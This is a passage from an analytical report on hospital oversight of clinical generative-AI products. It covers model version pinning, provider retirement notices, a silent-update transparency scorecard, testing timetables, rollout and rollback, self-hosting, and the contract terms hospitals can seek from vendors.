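FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. The provider groups answered that manufacturers should do it. But at the November 2024 meeting, one speaker, Dr. Dreyer, suggested that FDA consider giving responsibilities to "deployers" as well. He also recommended tracking the device's immediate performance and separately validating any changes to the foundation model, according to FDA's minutes.

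The two positions can be combined. In the emergency example, the manufacturer is much better placed to run a benchmark every night, and one run can cover all its customers. But it may never learn that a patient whom the device reassured later arrived at the hospital by ambulance. The hospital has that record, so it could report the case even if the manufacturer did all the testing.

Such reports would need to identify the model version involved. If they also gave the date of each missed emergency, FDA could look for a cluster after an update. Without the version and date, the errors might look unrelated. In an earlier letter, the American Hospital Association asked FDA to update its adverse event reporting system to reflect problems particular to AI, such as bias, hallucinations and drift.

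An outside organization could also help find these clusters. An FDA contract with ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, became public in November 2026. If its work for FDA extends to generative AI, ECRI might be able to compare reports from different manufacturers' devices that use the same model and find patterns that no single manufacturer could see.

Making "developers" responsible doesn't by itself settle who must give notice, because the word can mean either the device manufacturer or the company that trained the model. If it means only the manufacturer, the manufacturer has a stronger reason to monitor its device and demand notice from its supplier, but the supplier can still refuse. FDA has asked about contracts and technical controls, and the master file would add a voluntary promise. A manufacturer with little bargaining power might get neither a contract term nor a promise,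 and would then have to rely on its own tests to detect model changes.

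## Version pinning: freezing a model or following its updates

A vendor that builds on a hosted model has some control over when the model changes. It can pin its product to a snapshot, one fixed version of the model, until someone decides to switch. Or it can call an alias, a name that the model provider points to newer versions as they come out. This section covers model updates, not data drift. Model providers announce most updates to the vendor, not the hospital, so the hospital can still be surprised.

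### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version or is an alias whose underlying model can change. OpenAI puts a date in its snapshot names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Anthropic dropped the dates with its Claude 4.6 generation, but Abraham and Bucknall report that the undated names also refer to fixed versions. DeepSeek's undated deepseek-chat is an alias that moved through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

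An alias can move a product onto an unfinished model. In January 2026, Google switched its gemini-flash-latest alias to a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI and Microsoft both advise against using preview models for important work.

Snapshots are also temporary, because model providers retire old versions. The table combines OpenAI's deprecation policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Microsoft's lifecycle policy for Azure, Google's release notes for its Gemini API, and the version policy of Google Cloud, which offers Gemini models separately.

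| Service | Notice before retirement | What then happens to requests for the old version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, as little as two weeks for previews | They fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | They fail or go to a newer model, depending on the deployment |
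| Google's Gemini API | From none to 29 days in recent cases | They go to a newer model |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | They typically fail |

On Azure, a customer with a standard deployment chooses one of three update settings. The deployment can switch to a new version when Microsoft makes that version the default, switch only when its current version retires, or never switch, in which case it stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates. Customers who reserve capacity always have to migrate themselves. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on March 31, 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. A hospital should ask which setting its vendor uses, because the first allows the model to change long before the current version retires.

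Within a year, Google went from shutting models down to redirecting requests for some of them to newer models. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a model that had been shut down as "completely turned off". On October 8, 2026, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, it had said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated two of them 45 days later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements. Since December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can break existing software.

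Google tied each of these changes to a named version and a date, so they weren't silent updates. But no error message would alert a vendor that missed the notice.

How long a model version stays available also depends on the host. On November 16, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had begun redirecting requests for it. In June, Microsoft listed Azure's retirement date for GPT-4.1 as October 14, 2026, which is three months before OpenAI's own retirement date.

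Published notice periods aren't always reliable. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy is to give six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. A developer on the OpenAI community forum objected that the shutdown came "without required notice".

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026) assesses how much outsiders can learn about changes to hosted models. It scores nine model providers on 29 questions about version names, release notes, retirement policies, whether safety evaluations identify the version tested, and whether outsiders may monitor the model. One researcher scored the providers from their public documentation, archived web pages and ordinary API responses, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

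The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| What the provider does | Providers, of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned names through its API | 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 |
| Documents names that customers can pin | 5 |
| Documents changes in behavior for each version | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both) |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
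| Marks safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 |

GPT-5 illustrates the last two rows. OpenAI's safety report for the model gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers use snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't match these names to snapshots, so a vendor that cites it can't prove that the results apply to the model in its product.

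The total score measures disclosure, not stability. A provider that changed its models every week would score well if it documented each change. Small differences between providers also mean little because there was only one scorer. For a hospital, the individual answers are more useful than the ranking, especially the answer on whether its vendor's supplier documents changes in model behavior.

The missing verification is technically possible. Replicate, one of seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall also examined, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the model's files. Any change to the files produces a different hash, and customers can still call old versions by their hashes.

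### Why behavior can change under a pinned name

Microsoft states that the weights of generally available models on Azure are fixed and that its security patches don't affect outputs. This promise is valuable, but weights are only one part of the system. In 2025, faulty serving software at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers while the model names stayed the same, and the study that tracked 189 endpoints found 37 suspected changes that weren't reflected in the endpoints' names. In its definitions, Anthropic says that "legacy" models no longer receive updates, but it doesn't say what updates an active model might receive.

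The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't. If a vendor moved from OpenAI to Azure, the filter could block some clinical text even though the snapshot was the same, as happened with the London hospitals' discharge summaries. Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

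Even when the language model is pinned, the vendor can still change everything around it, and some of those changes will be unavoidable. OpenAI plans to shut down Whisper and several newer transcription models on February 26, 2027, so a note-writing tool that uses one of them will need new speech recognition even if its language model stays the same. A regression test that starts from transcripts would miss any new errors in drug names caused by the new speech recognition.

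It is getting harder for outsiders to check whether a model has stayed pinned. B3IT, the inexpensive test that looks for tied tokens, needs a temperature near zero. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version it released in October 2026, so B3IT can't run as designed on Anthropic's newest models. Google deprecated the setting in July. Model equality testing can still run because it needs only text. Hospitals should keep rerunning their saved cases even when a vendor assures them that the model is pinned.

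### The case for freezing

If a product stays on the version a hospital tested, the test results remain valid for as long as the patients and the rest of the system stay similar. Staff also know when a new version will arrive and can prepare for it. A tuberculosis program in KwaZulu-Natal that controlled its software version could have set a new threshold before moving to CAD4TB 7 and avoided missing three times as many cases.

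Freezing also makes a decline in performance easier to explain, because if the whole product stays fixed, the cause must be data drift. With an alias, the model and the patients can both change in the same week.

Pinned models also seem to stay reasonably stable at some providers, since the study of 189 endpoints found no suspected changes at OpenAI. But an unchanged model can still perform worse over time. The performance of the imitation sepsis models built by STAT and MIT declined without any updates, in one case almost to chance. A frozen language model also keeps its faults and its old knowledge of treatment guidelines. If a note-writing tool sometimes halves a paracetamol dose, pinning preserves that error until the vendor corrects it or moves to a better model. Because the error stays the same, staff can at least learn to look for it.

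### The case for following updates

Customers who follow an alias receive fixes automatically. New versions are also often better, as the tuberculosis software and most of the repeated clinical tests showed. But performance declined in some of those tests, so the evidence supports updating only after testing.

A hospital may not be able to test every update. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within 106 days in 2026. Clinicians need about 133 hours to score 400 cases on two versions, so testing the three upgrades would have taken about 400 hours. A hospital that followed them all would probably have tested most of them superficially or not at all.

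The best argument against freezing a model is that the vendor will eventually retire it. Azure normally retires a model after 18 months, and Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks on the Gemini API. Waiting also makes the change bigger when it comes. An Azure customer who kept GPT-4o until Azure retired it went straight to GPT-5.1, and prompts written for the old model may work poorly with one that differs so much.

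One large change that a hospital has tested seems safer than several small ones that it hasn't. For most clinical products, the sensible policy is probably to pin the version and plan to upgrade once or twice a year, with a faster route for fixes to dangerous faults. This only works if the provider keeps each version available until the next planned upgrade.

### A 60-day notice and a hospital's timetable

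On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on January 22, 2027. Suppose a note-writing tool runs on that model. The durations below are assumptions, except for the scoring time, which comes from dividing the earlier figure of 133 hours among four clinicians who can each spare eight hours a week.

| Step | Time needed | Finished on |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor adapts its prompts to the new model and tests them | 21 days | December 14 |
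| Hospital gets access and runs its 400 saved cases | 3 days | December 17 |
| Clinicians score the old and new notes | 29 days | January 15 |
| **Old model retires** | | **January 22** |
| Hospital does a shadow run on live visits | 28 days | February 12 |
| Committee reviews the results and approves the change | 14 days | February 26 |

The process takes 95 days, so the hospital would finish 35 days late, even if nobody took time off at the end of December. The shadow run would also be cut short, because the old model becomes unavailable a week after the run begins. Doing the shadow run while clinicians score the notes would solve that problem and save 28 days, but approval would still come a week too late.

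The same 95 days would have fitted some recent notices and not others.

| Model and service | Notice | Compared with 95 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI | 183 days | 88 days to spare |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI | 92 days | 3 days short |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic | 60 days | 35 days short |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini API | 29 days | 66 days short |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini API | 14 days | 81 days short |
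| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini API | None | 95 days short |

Google released Gemini 4 Argon, then its most capable model, in October 2026. According to Releasebot, requests for it will go to another model from December 15.

A vendor can gain time by starting to plan its move before the retirement notice arrives. Anthropic publishes the earliest date it could retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is November 9, 2027, so a vendor could plan to move by the summer of 2027. On Azure the retirement date is known from the start, but Microsoft picks the official replacement only 90 to 120 days beforehand, so a vendor that wants more time has to choose a replacement itself.

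Data residency rules can also delay a move to a newer model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app wrote that the app's data had to stay in Canada, but the recommended replacements seemed to run only elsewhere. Google Cloud added a Canadian location for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 9, 2026. Before then, a hospital with similar privacy rules might have been unable to start a shadow run.

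The hospital also needs to decide what should happen if time runs out before the replacement model has passed all its tests. If the vendor doesn't switch models, the tool stops working and clinicians write their own notes for a few weeks, which is inconvenient but safe. But for a device that tells patients when to seek emergency care, an outage might do more harm than a partly tested replacement.

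### Shadow runs, staged rollout and rollback

A shadow run is most useful while both versions are still available, because the hospital can then compare the notes the two versions produce for the same live visits. Those visits also cover accents, drugs and clinics that a fixed set of cases may lack.

Running a second model adds fees and takes up reviewers' time, and the privacy agreement must allow that model to receive patients' data. To save time, software could pick out the pairs of notes that list different drugs, doses or allergies, and clinicians could review those along with a random sample of the rest.

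A shadow run can't show how people respond to the new version. If the new version's notes read more smoothly, clinicians may check them less carefully, and the hospital can only find out by letting some clinicians use it. baeke.info (2026), summarizing Microsoft's advice on moving between model generations, reports that small initial releases are necessary because pre-release tests can miss problems that appear in live use.

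Suppose the tool writes 1,000 notes a week, and an update raises the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%. Reviewers check 50 of the new version's notes a week, and the CUSUM chart from the Stanford section takes about 500 reviewed notes to raise an alarm.

| Share of notes from the new version | Notes reviewed per week | Time until the alarm | Additional serious errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
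| 100% | 50 | 10 weeks | 200 |
| 10% | 50 | 10 weeks | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 5 weeks | 10 |

Starting with a tenth of the notes prevents 180 errors with the same amount of reviewing. But ten weeks is longer than Anthropic's 60 days' notice, so Anthropic might retire the old model before the alarm. Reviewing all 100 of the new version's notes each week would solve this, but it would take clinicians about 17 hours.

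The hospital should choose the first users of the new version at random, because volunteers may be more careful or see simpler cases. It should also keep reviewing a few of the old version's notes, which would help it tell a bad update from a change in the patients.

Returning to the old version, known as rollback, is simple only if the vendor has kept everything used with it, including its prompts and thresholds. Prompts rewritten for the new model may not suit the old one, and a threshold chosen for new scores can be badly wrong for old ones. The hospital and vendor should agree in advance on what would trigger a rollback and who can order it. Once the old model has been retired, it may be available only through another host that still serves it, or through dedicated capacity if the provider offers any. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic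 retired it from its own API, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but a hospital can't rely on that if it needs the old model soon.

A vendor can also move some tasks to the new model and keep others on the old one. In Microsoft's worked example, the migration ends in such a split by design. If the new model wrote better histories but made more dosing errors, a vendor might use it only for histories until the dosing errors were fixed. The hospital would then have to monitor two models, and the old one would still have a retirement date.

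### Models that the hospital hosts itself

A hospital can avoid retirement dates by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Staff can record a hash of the model files and check it at any time to prove that the files have not changed. None of the nine providers in the Scorecard offers such proof. Staff can also keep the old version for years and run it on new patients' data to separate the effect of an update from that of data drift.

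To pin a model, a hospital has to freeze its numerical precision, serving software, prompts and filters as well as its weights, and it has to test its own security patches. The hospital can cause a silent update itself if an employee upgrades the serving software without telling the people who monitor the tool.

Cost limits self-hosting. A hospital that hosts a model needs suitable hardware, engineers to maintain it and someone on call at night in case it fails. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer found the cost of maintaining clinical AI far higher than expected, so a small hospital is unlikely to find self-hosting cheap. Self-hosting also doesn't help with most finished products, because the vendor chooses the model. A vendor could host an open-weight model for many hospitals, which would spread the cost and prevent another company from deciding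 when the model is retired. The hospitals would still depend on the vendor to disclose any changes it made.

### What to ask for in a contract

Regulators give hospitals few rights over updates, so most of what a hospital needs has to come from its contract with the vendor.

| Term | What it gives the hospital | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Dated notice of changes to the model, prompts, filters, speech recognition or thresholds | Time to rerun saved cases | The vendor can't pass on a notice that it never received |
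| Access to the new version before the switch | A regression test and a shadow run | Both need staff time |
| The right to delay | Time to finish testing | It ends when the provider retires the old model |
| A version identifier with every output | A way to link errors to an update | It may cover the model but not the prompts |
| A choice between stopping and switching at retirement | No untested replacement | The tool may be unavailable for weeks |
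| Permission to test the product and share the results | Pooled evidence from several hospitals | The model provider's own terms may still apply |

A vendor's model supplier limits what the vendor can promise hospitals. A vendor that gets 60 days' notice from Anthropic can't guarantee its hospitals 95 days with the old model after that notice. It could instead promise to test each likely replacement soon after release and give hospitals access to it at the same time. A vendor that uses Azure can also tell hospitals each deployment's model version and update setting, which take minutes to look up in the Azure portal.

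Model providers expect customers to do the testing. Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before a model is retired, and OpenAI advises running representative requests through the old and new models and comparing the results. For a clinical product, that customer is usually the vendor, and the hospital may never see the results unless its contract requires the vendor to share them.

Hospital leaders have begun to focus on the period after installation. In *‘AI is a living organism’*, Dyrda (2026) spoke with the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians about what vendors owe health systems once a product is live. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association now assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and health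 care organizations. That division is easier to apply if the contract states who must announce an update and who must test it.

A contract won't relieve the hospital of its own duties. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, argues in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026) that hospitals can't transfer their responsibility to vendors. A contractual right to 90 days of testing is of little use to a hospital that has no saved cases and no clinicians with time to score them.

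Terms of service can also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers limit benchmarking, either directly or through broader rules against using the service to compete. Cohere, which came second on the Scorecard, bans use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The host Together AI has a similar ban. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI rely on the broader rules, and it is less certain how far these cover benchmarking.

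These rules probably don't stop a hospital from checking its own note-writing tool, since it isn't building a rival model and the providers recommend testing. The risk is greater for a group of hospitals that publishes a comparison of several models, or for a company that monitors products for hospitals. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing in the public interest. Until one exists, a hospital should get the vendor's written permission to test the product, keep the outputs and share the results with other hospitals. It should also ask the vendor to confirm that its agreement with the model provider allows this.
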